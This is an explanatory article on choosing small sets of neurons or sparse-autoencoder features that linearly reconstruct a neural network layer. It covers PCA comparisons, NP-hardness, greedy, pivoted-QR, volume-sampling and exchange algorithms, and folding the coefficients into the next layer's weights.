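# Selecting small sets of neurons or sparse-autoencoder features that reconstruct a layer

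## What does it mean for a few neurons to reconstruct a layer?

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out a new list, with one number from each neuron. In the simplest design, a neuron multiplies every incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum (for example ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero). The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Many language models use a gated design, in which each activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them first passed through the nonlinear function. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) gives the formula $h = \sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x)$, where $x$ is the incoming vector, $\sigma$ is the nonlinear function, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The neurons are the entries of $h$,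 before the next matrix mixes them.

Six layers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B contain 86,016 neurons, or 14,336 per layer (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*). Trained networks are often highly redundant (Chee, Damle and colleagues, 2021, *Model Preserving Compression for Neural Networks*), so the activations of some neurons largely predict those of the others. Column subset selection is the problem of finding a few neurons from which the rest of the layer can be computed with as little error as possible.

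The problem is older than its use on neural networks, and questionnaires are a simple example. In *A Statistical View of Column Subset Selection*, Sood and Hastie (2023) applied their method to a personality test of 44 questions. The method selected fewer than half of the questions, and these appeared to capture the relevant information in the whole survey.

### The activation matrix and its columns

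Run the network on $n$ inputs and write down what every neuron in one layer does. The result is the activation matrix $A$, a table with one row per input (for a language model, usually one row per token) and one column per neuron. Here is a made-up layer of three neurons on four inputs:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
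| Input 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose we keep neurons 1 and 2 and drop neuron 3. In a linear reconstruction, we estimate the missing column by multiplying each kept column by a number and adding the results. The best estimate here is 2.5 times neuron 1 plus 1 times neuron 2, which gives 2.5, 1, 2.5, 1. It is correct on inputs 2 and 4 and off by 0.5 on inputs 1 and 3. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences, which is 0.5 here.

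In general, let $S$ be the set of $k$ neurons to keep and $A_S$ the part of the table that holds their columns. The problem is to choose $S$, together with a matrix $T$ of coefficients, so as to minimise

$$\|A - A_S T\|_F^2,$$

where the subscript $F$ means that we square every entry of the difference and add them all up. Each column of $T$ holds the recipe for one neuron. Numerical analysts call the pair of $A_S$ and $T$ an interpolative decomposition.

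Sood and Hastie write this as one minimisation inside another, and the inner one is much easier. Once $S$ is fixed, the best coefficients for reconstructing each discarded neuron come from an ordinary least-squares regression of its column on the kept columns. If the kept columns are linearly independent, the solution has a closed form, $T = (A_S^\top A_S)^{-1} A_S^\top A$.

The span of the kept columns is the set of all columns we can make by scaling and adding them. In the toy table, neurons 1 and 2 span exactly the columns of the form $(a, b, a, b)$. Neuron 3 is $(2, 1, 3, 1)$, which does not have that form, and $(2.5, 1, 2.5, 1)$ is the nearest column that does. Least squares finds the nearest column in the span, which is called the orthogonal projection. The error is at right angles to the span, so by Pythagoras the squared length of a column is the squared length of its projection plus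 the squared error. Minimising the error is therefore equivalent to maximising the length of the projections, which is how *Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2016) states the problem.

The outer minimisation, over $S$, is the hard one. Keeping neurons 2 and 3 leaves an error of only 0.077, and keeping neurons 1 and 3 leaves 0.4. Neurons 1 and 2 are the worst pair, even though they look like the natural choice because neuron 3 is roughly a mixture of them. With three neurons we can try every pair, but there are about $10^{35}$ ways to choose ten neurons out of 14,336. Finding the exact optimum is NP-complete, so in practice people use algorithms that find a good set but not necessarily the best one.

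Some earlier work used a simpler method than linear combination, grouping neurons with similar activations and letting one member stand in for the whole group. Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, replaced the single stand-in with a linear combination of kept neurons. A kept neuron can then help to reconstruct many others, and a neuron that is a scaled copy of another no longer counts as different from it. They also warn that exact equality between a neuron and its linear combination "virtually never holds for real-world neural networks". A reconstruction is therefore nearly always an approximation, and anyone reporting one has to say how good it is.

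The usual measure is the share explained, which is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the total squared activation. The squared entries of the toy table sum to 19, so keeping neurons 1 and 2 explains $1 - 0.5/19$, or 97.4%. This somewhat overstates how well the pair does, because part of the total comes from each neuron's average level, which a constant could predict without using any neuron. People therefore usually centre the table first by subtracting each column's mean. The error for neurons 1 and 2 stays at 0.5, but the total falls to 4.75 and the share explained falls to 89.5%.

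After centring, the share explained is also called variance explained. For a single target it is $R^2$, which Das and Kempe (2011) maximise in *Submodular meets Spectral*. For a whole layer it is the average of the neurons' $R^2$ values, weighted by each neuron's variance, so a neuron that varies little can be reconstructed very badly with little effect on the average.

### Why not use principal components?

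Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to shrink a table, and for any given $k$, no other linear method has a lower error. It finds the $k$ directions, each a weighted mixture of the original columns, that together capture as much of the table as possible. PCA is computed with the singular value decomposition (SVD). *An Improved Approximation Algorithm for the Column Subset Selection Problem* (Boutsidis, Mahoney and Drineas, 2008) compares the error of column selection with the SVD's error, because no choice of $k$ columns can have a lower one. On the uncentred toy table, the best two directions leave an error of 0.059, while the best two neurons leave 0.077 because each must be an original column rather than a mixture.

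Chosen columns are easier to interpret than principal directions. The first direction in the toy example is 0.31 times neuron 1 plus 0.13 times neuron 2 plus 0.94 times neuron 3, which is readable enough. With 14,336 neurons, a direction is a list of 14,336 weights, typically few of them zero, and Sood and Hastie say that statisticians look for alternatives because such mixtures are dense. A chosen column is a unit of the network, so a researcher can look up the inputs on which it is most active, trace the weights into and out of it, or ablate it (replace its activation with zero or its mean) and see what changes downstream. A researcher can also remove a principal direction from the activations, but doing so generally alters every neuron at once.

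In practice, computing even one principal component also requires running the whole layer and then multiplying by a matrix, whereas a selected set requires only the values of the selected neurons. Chee and colleagues needed this property to shrink networks. Each column of their table holds one neuron's activations after the nonlinear function, so keeping a column means keeping an existing neuron. There is no clear way to work backwards through that function from a principal direction to a new neuron that computes it.

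A kept neuron may still be hard to understand. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they are active on several kinds of input with no obvious connection. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Selecting that neuron identifies it as useful for reconstructing the layer, but we may not be able to give a short description of what it responds to.

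### Sparse autoencoders

Polysemantic neurons are a large part of the reason why interpretability researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The working hypothesis, called superposition, is that a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons, by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. An SAE is a small network that tries to recover such directions. It rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

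$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_i$ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and the $f_i(x)$ are mostly zero. Each pair of a direction $d_i$ and its activation $f_i$ is a latent.

The SAE computes the activations $f_i(x)$ with one linear map followed by ReLU. Bricken and colleagues trained theirs to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the sum of the $f_i$, which pushes most of them to zero. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) controlled the number of active latents directly and trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

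*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "latent" from "feature" because researchers are trying to find out whether a given latent matches anything the network represents. A latent's activation, like a principal component's, depends on the whole layer, so running only a few neurons isn't enough to compute it.

### One small set, or a few units at a time

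The phrase "a few units reconstruct the layer" means different things for a selected set of neurons and for an SAE. Column subset selection picks one set of neurons and uses it for every input. An SAE uses only a few latents on each input, but they can change from one input to the next. For example, if a thousand inputs each activate ten latents and no two inputs share any, reconstructing each input takes ten latents, but reconstructing all of them takes ten thousand.

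Signal processing has long made this distinction. *Structured Compressed Sensing* (2011) separates vectors that each have few nonzero entries from vectors whose nonzero entries all fall in the same places. In the dictionary selection problem that Das and Kempe study, one chooses a dictionary of at most $d$ items, then approximates each target with the best $k$ of them, where $k$ is smaller than $d$. If the targets are activation vectors, an SAE has a small $k$ and usually a very large $d$. Column subset selection has no separate $k$, since every kept neuron is available for every input.

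Evidence from language models suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Shilov and colleagues ran ten million prompts through Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they recorded the five neurons in each layer with the largest estimated influence on the predicted next token. They then searched for groups of neurons that repeatedly appeared together. One group has six neurons, each in a different layer, and promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an".

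The test of the group used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. On prompts ending in "an", ablating the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six neurons and four generally active ones, while ablating everything else in the six MLP layers, gave a median of 0.053.

The six neurons, out of 86,016, suffice for one kind of prediction on one kind of prompt, but they do not reconstruct six layers. Other prompts depend on other groups of neurons, and the search found thousands of these groups. Only 17 neurons in the thirty layers searched ranked among the five most influential on more than a fifth of all prompts. Even with all the groups, each of up to 128 neurons, the method accounted for at least one layer's contribution on just 10.3% of held-out prompts, though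 some of the shortfall may be due to the search. The small number of neurons needed per prompt therefore does not imply that some small fixed set would work for all prompts.

### What a small set is for, and what "minimal" means

The most obvious reason to want a small reconstructing set is that it leaves less to explain. If 500 neurons accurately determine the other 13,836, researchers need to explain only those 500 and can describe the rest with a table of coefficients. Another reason is to save computing resources. Chee and colleagues wanted smaller networks that make the same decision as the original on each example, with little or no retraining.

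Chau and colleagues approached the problem through verification, which means proving that a network behaves as specified on a whole range of inputs. Smaller networks are easier to verify, but a proof about a small network is useless if nothing connects it to the large one. Formulas that relate each deleted neuron to the kept ones connect the two networks, and if the error is bounded, a proof about the small network can in principle extend to the large one.

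For all of these uses, how small the set can be depends on the permitted error, the inputs and the kind of decoder (the rule that rebuilds the layer from what was kept). Chee and colleagues define their target as the smallest $k$ whose error stays below a stated fraction of the size of $A$, so a looser tolerance allows a smaller set.

The choice of inputs matters because $A$ contains only the neurons' activations on those inputs. Two neurons may be interchangeable on English prose but differ completely on computer code. The number of inputs matters too. With 1,000 tokens, every column has 1,000 entries, so any 1,000 linearly independent columns rebuild all 14,336 neurons perfectly on those tokens, which is no evidence that they will do so on the next one. Sood and Hastie therefore treat the selected set as an estimate of the set that would be best for the whole population of inputs. Chau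 and colleagues found that, on small image classifiers, the error on unseen inputs stayed close to the error on the inputs used for selection, and was mostly lower. That is reassuring, but text is far more varied than the standard image sets they used.

The decoder is the easiest of the three to overlook, but it can change how many neurons are needed. In the toy table, purely linear recipes need two neurons to keep the error within 0.5. If each recipe may also include a constant, neuron 3 alone is enough, with an error of 0.36. Nonlinear decoders can make a much larger difference. Shi and colleagues discuss two features stored in a single number. Every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly once the features are rare enough. A set of neurons that reconstructs a layer poorly with a linear decoder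 may therefore still carry the missing information in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can recover.

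## How are the neurons chosen, and how close to the best choice can an algorithm get?

If the inputs are fixed and the decoder is linear, least squares gives the coefficients for any set of neurons, so the only remaining choice is which set to keep. The layer has $p$ neurons and, as before, there are $n$ inputs. With $p = 14{,}336$, there are about $10^{940}$ sets of 500 neurons, which is too many to try.

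### Why the search is hard

An algorithm can search a very large space quickly if the problem's structure lets it rule out most options without examining them. A navigation app, for example, finds the shortest route between two towns in a moment, even though the number of possible routes is astronomical. Column subset selection apparently has no such structure. *Column Subset Selection Is NP-Complete* (Shitov, 2017) settled whether the problem is NP-complete, a question that had stayed open through several decades of work.

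NP-completeness is defined for yes-or-no questions, such as whether some set of $k$ neurons has an error of at most $b$. We can check a proposed set quickly by running the regressions, where "quickly" means in time polynomial in the size of the table. The class NP consists of the problems for which we can quickly check a proposed solution in this way. A problem in NP is NP-complete if we can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

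Ipsen and Saibaba (2025), in *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard*, prove hardness for a family of related criteria. One of these is the volume of the chosen columns, which is length for one column, the area of a parallelogram for two, and so on. The proofs start from a puzzle on Karp's 1972 list of NP-complete problems. Given $3M$ items and a collection of triples, the goal is to find $M$ triples that together contain every item exactly once. Each triple becomes a column with $3M$ entries, $1/\sqrt{3}$ at its three items and zero elsewhere. Every column then has length 1, and two columns are at right angles exactly when their triples share no item. The volume of $M$ such columns is at most 1, and it reaches 1 only if they are all at right angles. A fast method for finding the $M$ columns of largest volume would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

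We might settle for a nearly optimal set. A polynomial-time approximation scheme would provide, for any $\varepsilon > 0$, a fast algorithm whose error is within a factor $1 + \varepsilon$ of the best. In their summary of known results, Ipsen and Saibaba report that no such scheme exists for reconstruction error if the Unique Games Conjecture (an unproved but widely used assumption in complexity theory) is true.

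These results apply to the worst possible table, and activations from a trained network may be much easier. We can also check how well an algorithm did on a particular layer without knowing the best set, by comparing its error with that of PCA, which no set of $k$ neurons can beat. If the selected set's error is 5% above PCA's, it is at most 5% above the best set's. A large gap is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have chosen badly or no set of $k$ neurons may come close to PCA.

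### A layer of three neurons

A small example shows how most of the algorithms differ. Here are three neurons on three inputs, and we want to keep two of the neurons.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Input 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The squared lengths of the columns are 16, 16 and 19, so the total squared activation is 51. (We leave the table uncentred to keep the numbers simple.)

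If we keep neurons 1 and 2, the best estimate of neuron 3 is 0.75 times their sum, which gives (3, 3, 0) and an error of 1. If we keep neurons 1 and 3, the best estimate of neuron 2 is 1.2 times neuron 3 minus 0.9 times neuron 1. This gives (0, 3.6, 1.2), while neuron 2 is actually (0, 4, 0), so the error is $0.4^2 + 1.2^2 = 1.6$. By symmetry, keeping neurons 2 and 3 also gives an error of 1.6. The best pair is therefore neurons 1 and 2.

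PCA with two directions leaves an error equal to the smallest eigenvalue of $A^\top A$, which is $(35 - \sqrt{1161})/2$, or about 0.46. The best pair of neurons leaves more than twice that error, because each of its directions must be a single neuron.

The best pair, neurons 1 and 2, explains $1 - 1/51$, or 98%, of the total. But both neurons are zero on the third input, so the reconstruction is zero there and misses the layer's only activity on that input. The third input contributes only 1 to the total of 51, so capturing it would add almost nothing to the score.

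### One neuron at a time

Greedy forward selection starts with an empty set and keeps adding whichever neuron lowers the error most. Write $a_j$ for the column of neuron $j$. On its own, neuron $j$ explains this much of the squared activation of the whole layer:

$$\frac{\sum_i (a_i \cdot a_j)^2}{\|a_j\|^2}.$$

For neuron 1 this is $(16^2 + 0^2 + 12^2)/16 = 25$, and neuron 2 gets the same score. For neuron 3 it is $(12^2 + 12^2 + 19^2)/19$, or about 34.2, so we add neuron 3 first. We then subtract from each column its projection onto neuron 3 and score the remainders in the same way. Neurons 1 and 2 tie, and adding either one leaves a final error of 1.6. Because neuron 3 resembles both of the others, it is the best single summary of the layer, but it overlaps too much with either one to make a good pair, and the procedure cannot remove it once it has been added.

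The amount of computation is moderate. Computing every dot product between neurons takes about $np^2$ operations, and each round after that takes about $p^2$. *Incremental Column Subset Selection via Conditional Determinantal Point Processes* (Grigori and Xue, 2026) describes the same rule under the name nuclear maximisation, which Fornace and Lindsey introduced for a closely related matrix problem.

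Backward elimination instead starts with every neuron and repeatedly drops the one whose removal raises the error least. In the example, dropping neuron 3 raises the error by 1 and dropping either of the others raises it by 1.6, so the method drops neuron 3 and finds the best pair. But the example is too small to be a real test, because choosing which of three neurons to drop means comparing all three possible pairs, which is exhaustive search. Getting from 14,336 neurons down to 500 takes 13,836 deletions. Even if each deletion is the best available, the final set may not be optimal, because an early deletion can be a mistake, just as an early addition can.

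Backward elimination is also slower. If we update the inverse of the dot-product matrix after each deletion instead of recomputing it, the full run takes about $p^3$ operations. For the related problem of sparse PCA, where each principal direction may use only a few of the original variables, Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis (2015) quote running times of $p^3$ for forward selection and $p^4$ for backward selection in *Optimal Sparse Linear Auto-Encoders and Sparse PCA*. Also, if some columns are exact combinations of others, which always happens when there are fewer inputs than neurons, many early deletions don't raise the error, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

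### Pivoted QR

Numerical analysts usually start with column-pivoted QR, which Businger and Golub introduced. It takes the longest column, subtracts from every other column its projection onto that one, and repeats with the remainders until it has $k$ columns. (A QR factorisation writes the table as a matrix of perpendicular unit columns times a triangular matrix, and pivoting means choosing which column to process next.) In the example, the longest column is neuron 3, with squared length 19. After the subtraction, neurons 1 and 2 both have squared length 8.4, so the algorithm again selects neuron 3 and one of those two, with an error of 1.6.

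The two greedy methods agree here, but they can differ. Pivoted QR scores a neuron only by how much of its own activation is still unexplained, whereas forward selection also counts how much the neuron would help reconstruct the others. With ten identical neurons, each of squared length 10, and an eleventh orthogonal to them with squared length 20, pivoted QR picks the eleventh and explains 20, while forward selection picks one of the ten and explains 100. However, pivoted QR doesn't need all the dot products between neurons, so it takes about $npk$ operations instead of $np^2$.

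Its worst case is very bad. A table's singular values are the square roots of the total squared activation along each of its principal directions. *Revisiting Column Subset Selection Through the Lens of Submodularity* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2026) restates the known bounds, which allow the $j$-th singular value of the chosen columns to be smaller than that of the full table by a factor of $2^j \sqrt{p - j}$. With 14,336 neurons, the factor for the hundredth singular value is around $10^{32}$. In practice the method usually works well, and much of the theory is an attempt to explain why.

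### Drawing neurons at random

Methods that choose neurons at random have some of the best guarantees. The simplest uses leverage scores. A neuron's leverage score is the sum of its squared weights in the top $k$ principal directions. The scores add up to $k$, and a high score means that the leading directions depend heavily on that neuron. We then draw neurons independently, with probabilities proportional to their scores.

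In the example, the scores are 0.728, 0.728 and 0.544. They correctly rank neurons 1 and 2 above neuron 3, whereas ranking by length puts neuron 3 first. But the draws are independent, so two draws return the same neuron 34% of the time and the best pair only 26% of the time.

This weakness gets worse in larger layers. Suppose a layer has 100 equally large groups of identical neurons, with the groups at right angles to each other and all the neurons equally long. One neuron from each group is enough to reconstruct the layer. But all the leverage scores are equal, so neurons are drawn uniformly at random, and it takes 519 draws on average to get at least one from every group. In general, independent draws need roughly $k \log k$ neurons to match the reconstruction that $k$ well-chosen neurons can give. Computing the leverage scores also requires the principal directions. An exact singular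 value decomposition takes about $np^2$ operations when there are more inputs than neurons, though randomised approximations take fewer.

Volume sampling avoids the duplicates by drawing the whole set at once, with probability proportional to its squared volume, $\det(A_S^\top A_S)$. A set containing two identical neurons has zero volume, so it is never drawn. The probabilities for the three-neuron layer are as follows.

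| Pair kept | Squared volume | Probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 256 | 4/9 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 160 | 5/18 | 1.6 |
| 2 and 3 | 160 | 5/18 | 1.6 |

The expected error is 4/3. In general, the expected squared error under volume sampling is at most $k + 1$ times the error of PCA with $k$ directions, so the limit here is $3 \times 0.463$, or 1.39.

The proof is short enough to give. When we add a column to a set, the volume is multiplied by the column's distance from the span of the set, in the same way that area is base times height. For a neuron $t$ outside the set $S$, the squared distance is therefore $\mathrm{vol}^2(S \cup t)/\mathrm{vol}^2(S)$, and the reconstruction error of $S$ is the sum of these ratios over all the discarded neurons. Now weight each set's error by the set's probability, which is itself proportional to $\mathrm{vol}^2(S)$. The denominators cancel and leave

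$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error}] = (k+1)\,\frac{\sum_{|T| = k+1} \mathrm{vol}^2(T)}{\sum_{|S| = k} \mathrm{vol}^2(S)}.$$

The factor $k + 1$ appears because each set $T$ of $k + 1$ neurons is counted $k + 1$ times, once with each member as the discarded neuron.

The fraction is at most PCA's error. The sum of squared volumes over all sets of a given size equals the sum of all products of that many distinct eigenvalues of $A^\top A$. In any product of $k + 1$ eigenvalues, the smallest ranks after the $k$-th largest, so every product in the numerator is a product from the denominator times one of these later eigenvalues. The numerator is then at most the denominator times the sum of the later eigenvalues, which is exactly PCA's error.

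At least one set of $k$ neurons must have an error no greater than the average, so some set always has an error of at most $k + 1$ times PCA's. This limits how much accuracy we lose by using individual neurons instead of PCA directions, but the bound is loose when $k$ is large. If PCA with 500 directions leaves 0.1% of the squared activation unexplained, the bound guarantees only that some set of 500 neurons leaves at most about half of it unexplained.

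Direct volume sampling can take a lot of computation. Grigori and Xue build on a faster related method, Cortinovis and Kressner's adaptive randomised pivoting. It draws the first neuron by leverage score. It then removes from every neuron's list of $k$ weights the part that lies along the chosen neuron's list, recomputes the scores and draws again. Near-copies of a chosen neuron have almost no score left, so the method rarely picks them. Once we have the principal directions, or a rough version of them from a random sketch of the table, the drawing takes about $pk^2$ operations. The same factor of $k + 1$ applies to the expected error, relative to PCA's error or, if we used a sketch, to the error of the approximate directions.

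The resulting distribution is a determinantal point process, a type of random set in which similar items are unlikely to appear together. Each neuron's overall chance of selection is its leverage score, so independent leverage sampling differs only in that it doesn't discourage selecting similar neurons together. Osinsky's algorithm removes the randomness by making each choice to minimise the expected error after the remaining choices, and the final set is guaranteed to be within the factor of $k + 1$, rather than within it on average.

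### Swapping after a first choice

Exchange methods can revise earlier choices, which forward selection and pivoted QR never do. They start from any reasonable set and swap a kept neuron for a discarded one whenever the swap increases the volume by more than some factor $f \geq 1$, stopping when no single swap qualifies. Gu and Eisenstat's strong rank-revealing QR works this way. In the example, pivoted QR chooses neurons 1 and 3, whose volume is $\sqrt{160}$, or about 12.6. Swapping neuron 3 for neuron 2 raises the volume to 16, a factor of 1.26, and gives the best pair. A threshold of $f = 1.3$ would block this swap, but users accept that risk because a threshold above 1 limits the number of swaps.

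The worst case is much better than for pivoted QR. Each singular value of the chosen columns is within a factor of $\sqrt{1 + f^2 k(p-k)}$ of the corresponding one for the full table. For 100 of 14,336 neurons and $f = 1$, the factor is about 1,200, compared with $10^{32}$ for pivoted QR. Grigori and Xue compare the method to hill climbing because it stops at a set that no single swap improves, even though two swaps might reach a better one.

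Speed has been the main obstacle. The older exchange algorithm Dominant keeps a score for every possible swap, and choosing 500 of 14,336 neurons gives 6.9 million of them. Osinsky and Kozyrev (2026), in *Subset selection for matrices by column exchange*, split each swap into two steps. They first add the column that raises the volume most, then drop the column whose removal lowers it least, scoring about 14,000 candidates in total. Their method assumes a table with $p$ columns, of which $k$ are kept, and $m \le k$ rows. For a layer, the rows could be the $m$ leading principal directions, with one column per neuron. One exchange then takes on the order of $pm$ operations, against $pk$ for Dominant. They also show that a better starting set reduces the number of exchanges needed.

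When their algorithm stops, there is a limit on the coefficients that rebuild the discarded columns. For each discarded column, the squares of its coefficients add up to at most

$$\frac{m + (c^2 - 1)k}{k - m + 1},$$

where $c$ is the threshold for a swap. With $c = 1$ and $k = m$ the limit is $m$, and with $k = 2m - 1$ it falls to 1. So if we keep about twice as many neurons as there are directions to cover, none of the recipes needs large coefficients. This matters because large coefficients amplify any error in the kept neurons, and compression methods fold the coefficients into the next layer's weights. Osinsky and Kozyrev credit *Faster Subset Selection for Matrices and Applications* (2012) with a greedy method that secures the $c = 1$ version of the limit, but its cost grows with the square of $p$, while theirs grows in proportion to $p$.

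### Does submodularity explain why greedy selection works?

A function that assigns a value to each set is submodular if it has diminishing returns. Adding an item to a large set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set inside the large one. In symbols, whenever $S \subset T$ and $x$ is outside $T$,

$$f(T \cup x) - f(T) \leq f(S \cup x) - f(S).$$

If $f$ is submodular, never decreases as the set grows and is zero on the empty set, greedy selection reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Selection by single swaps reaches at least half of the best possible value.

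Ipsen and Saibaba's 2026 paper applies this to column selection. Log-volume is submodular because a new column adds the logarithm of its distance from the span of the columns already chosen, and that distance cannot increase as the span grows. Volume itself is not submodular. With three perpendicular columns of lengths 2, 3 and 4, adding the last to the first raises the volume by 6 (from 2 to 8), while adding it to the first two raises the volume by 18 (from 6 to 24). Both steps add $\log 4$ to the log-volume. Pivoted QR always takes the column farthest from the current span, so it is the greedy algorithm for log-volume. If the columns are linearly independent and every singular value is at least 1, its log-volume is therefore at most 37% below the best. For strong rank-revealing QR with $f = 1$, the corresponding bound is 50%.

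Ipsen and Saibaba take the better figure to explain why plain pivoted QR is competitive with more elaborate methods. I would be more cautious about using the figures to choose between methods, because they are guarantees, and a method with a weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily give a worse result.

 If we start the exchange method from pivoted QR's own set, for instance, the volume can only go up.

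The guarantee also concerns log-volume, and it gives only a loose bound on reconstruction error. In the three-neuron layer, the smallest singular value is 0.68, so we have to rescale the table before the theorem applies. After rescaling, the theorem guarantees that pivoted QR comes within 0.89 of the best log-volume, which in this layer would allow an error 5.9 times the best. The actual error is 1.6 times the best.

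The guarantee weakens as the smallest singular value shrinks. Layers with many nearly redundant neurons are the ones worth reducing, and their smallest singular values are very small. For such tables, Ipsen and Saibaba add a little random noise so that no column is exactly redundant, and prove a bound that holds with high probability. The bound includes an extra term of up to $3k/2$ in log-volume. At $k = 10$, this term alone allows a factor of about three million in volume, and they note that the bound may be pessimistic.

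We also can't apply the 63% figure directly to the explained activation, because explained activation is not submodular. Suppose three neurons have activations (3, 0), (3, 1) and (0, 6) on two inputs, for a total squared activation of 55. The second neuron explains 21.7 by itself, but if we have already chosen the first, which explains 18, adding the second explains the remaining 37. The first two neurons are nearly identical, but their small difference points exactly along the third, so together they reconstruct it fully, while neither reconstructs it well alone. Das and Kempe handle such cases with a submodularity ratio, which measures how far an objective departs from diminishing returns. Their guarantee for greedy selection weakens as the ratio falls.

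### Keeping more neurons than directions

The comparisons so far match $k$ neurons against $k$ directions. The guarantees improve a great deal if we allow more neurons than directions. Magdon-Ismail and Boutsidis show how to choose $r$ of the original variables so that the error is at most $1 + O(k/r)$ times that of PCA with $k$ directions. (Their "sparse linear auto-encoders" are sparse in how many original variables each encoder direction uses, which makes them different from the sparse autoencoders of interpretability research.) Coming within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of PCA's error therefore takes on the order of $k/\varepsilon$ variables. For example, matching 100 directions to within 10% would take 1,000 neurons, up to a constant factor.

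They also prove a lower bound of the same order, so no algorithm can guarantee a much better result in general. The running time is about $npr + (n + p)r^2$. Their method uses existing column-selection algorithms. *Near-Optimal Column-Based Matrix Reconstruction* (Boutsidis, Drineas and Magdon-Ismail, 2014), part of that line of work, gives asymptotically optimal algorithms for both the total squared error and the error along the worst single direction.

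### Adding to a set we already have

Most of the sampling methods need to know $k$ in advance. If 50 neurons turn out to be too few, we have to draw a new set of 100, which may contain few of the original 50. Anyone who has already worked out what the first 50 do may then have to interpret most of the new set from scratch. Grigori and Xue have similar cases in mind, such as sensors that are already installed and examples that are already labeled.

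They draw the new columns from the determinantal process conditional on keeping the old ones. To do this, they remove from every neuron's weights the part that the kept neurons already account for, then sample as before. Adding $k_2$ neurons to $k_1$ takes about $p(k_1 k_2 + k_2^2)$ operations. The bound is weaker than for a single draw because the factors multiply. For two batches of 50, it is $51 \times 51 = 2{,}601$ times the error of the 100 directions, compared with 101 times for a single draw of 100. If we add neurons one at a time, the factor doubles at every step, similar to the powers of two in the worst case for pivoted QR.

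The penalty hardly showed in the experiments. Grigori and Xue ran each random method 50 times on two synthetic tables, a gene-expression dataset and 5,000 images of handwritten digits, and sampling in stages did about as well as sampling all at once. Independent leverage sampling was generally worse and more variable. The digits are the most informative case because their variance is spread over many directions. Pivoted QR did well on them up to about 60 columns, then fell steadily behind and ended up the worst method. Osinsky's deterministic algorithm had the lowest error at every size up to 300. None of these datasets contains neural activations, and the digits task was to select images rather than variables. Still, if a layer's variance is spread out in the same way, pivoted QR is a doubtful choice for sets of several hundred neurons.

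Another method sets a target error $\tau$ instead of fixing $k$. It adds approximate principal directions until the error left by $k$ of them is below $\tau/(k+1)$, then draws $k$ neurons, so the expected error is at most $\tau$. Because the method allows for the full factor of $k + 1$, it will probably keep more neurons than necessary whenever sampling does better than its bound.

### Training a network to choose

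Every method above assumes a linear decoder. If the decoder can be any function $H$, the problem is to minimise $\|H(A_S) - A\|_F^2$ over both $S$ and $H$, and we can train the selection and the decoder together by gradient descent. A concrete autoencoder (Abid, Balin and Zou, 2019) begins with $k$ selector units. Each holds a probability for every candidate, and training pushes these towards a single choice. Wu and Cheng (2021), in *Fractal Autoencoders for Feature Selection*, note that several units can settle on the same candidate, and that with very many candidates the probabilities may never concentrate on one. They instead give each candidate one non-negative weight and train the network to reconstruct the data twice, once from all the weighted candidates and once from the top $k$ alone. On gene-expression data, 800 genes chosen this way matched the linear reconstruction error of a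 standard set of 943. Neither method comes with a guarantee. Wu and Cheng's reported experiments used only the linear version of their method, so the results do not show how much a nonlinear decoder would help. Their ten baselines also omit pivoted QR and greedy forward selection, so we cannot tell whether the training improves on these algorithms, which need less computation.

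## How is a layer rebuilt from the neurons that were kept?

The linear methods all produce a set $S$ of kept neurons and a matrix $T$ of coefficients for rebuilding the rest. We can multiply the kept neurons' activations by $T$ to approximate the full layer. The next step in the network is usually another matrix multiplication, so we can merge $T$ into that step's weight matrix, and the network never has to compute the rebuilt neurons.

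### Folding the coefficients into the next layer

Let $W$ be the next weight matrix, with one row per neuron of the current layer, so that row $j$ holds the outgoing weights of neuron $j$. If $A \approx A_S T$, then

$$AW \approx (A_S T)W = A_S(TW).$$

The product $TW$ has $k$ rows instead of $p$, and the same number of columns as $W$. We compute it once, store it in place of $W$, and delete the dropped neurons together with their incoming weights. The result is an ordinary network with a narrower layer. Compression papers usually call this change to the weights a correction or compensation, or "folding" for short.

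In the first toy table, neuron 3 is roughly 2.5 times neuron 1, plus neuron 2. Suppose a neuron in the next layer gives the three of them weights of 1, −1 and 2. If we drop neuron 3, we can fold its weight of 2 into the other two weights, which become $1 + 2 \times 2.5 = 6$ for neuron 1 and $-1 + 2 \times 1 = 1$ for neuron 2. On the four inputs, the original sums are 5, 1, 7, 1, and the folded weights give 6, 1, 6, 1. Deleting neuron 3 without changing the other weights would give 1, −1, 1, −1.

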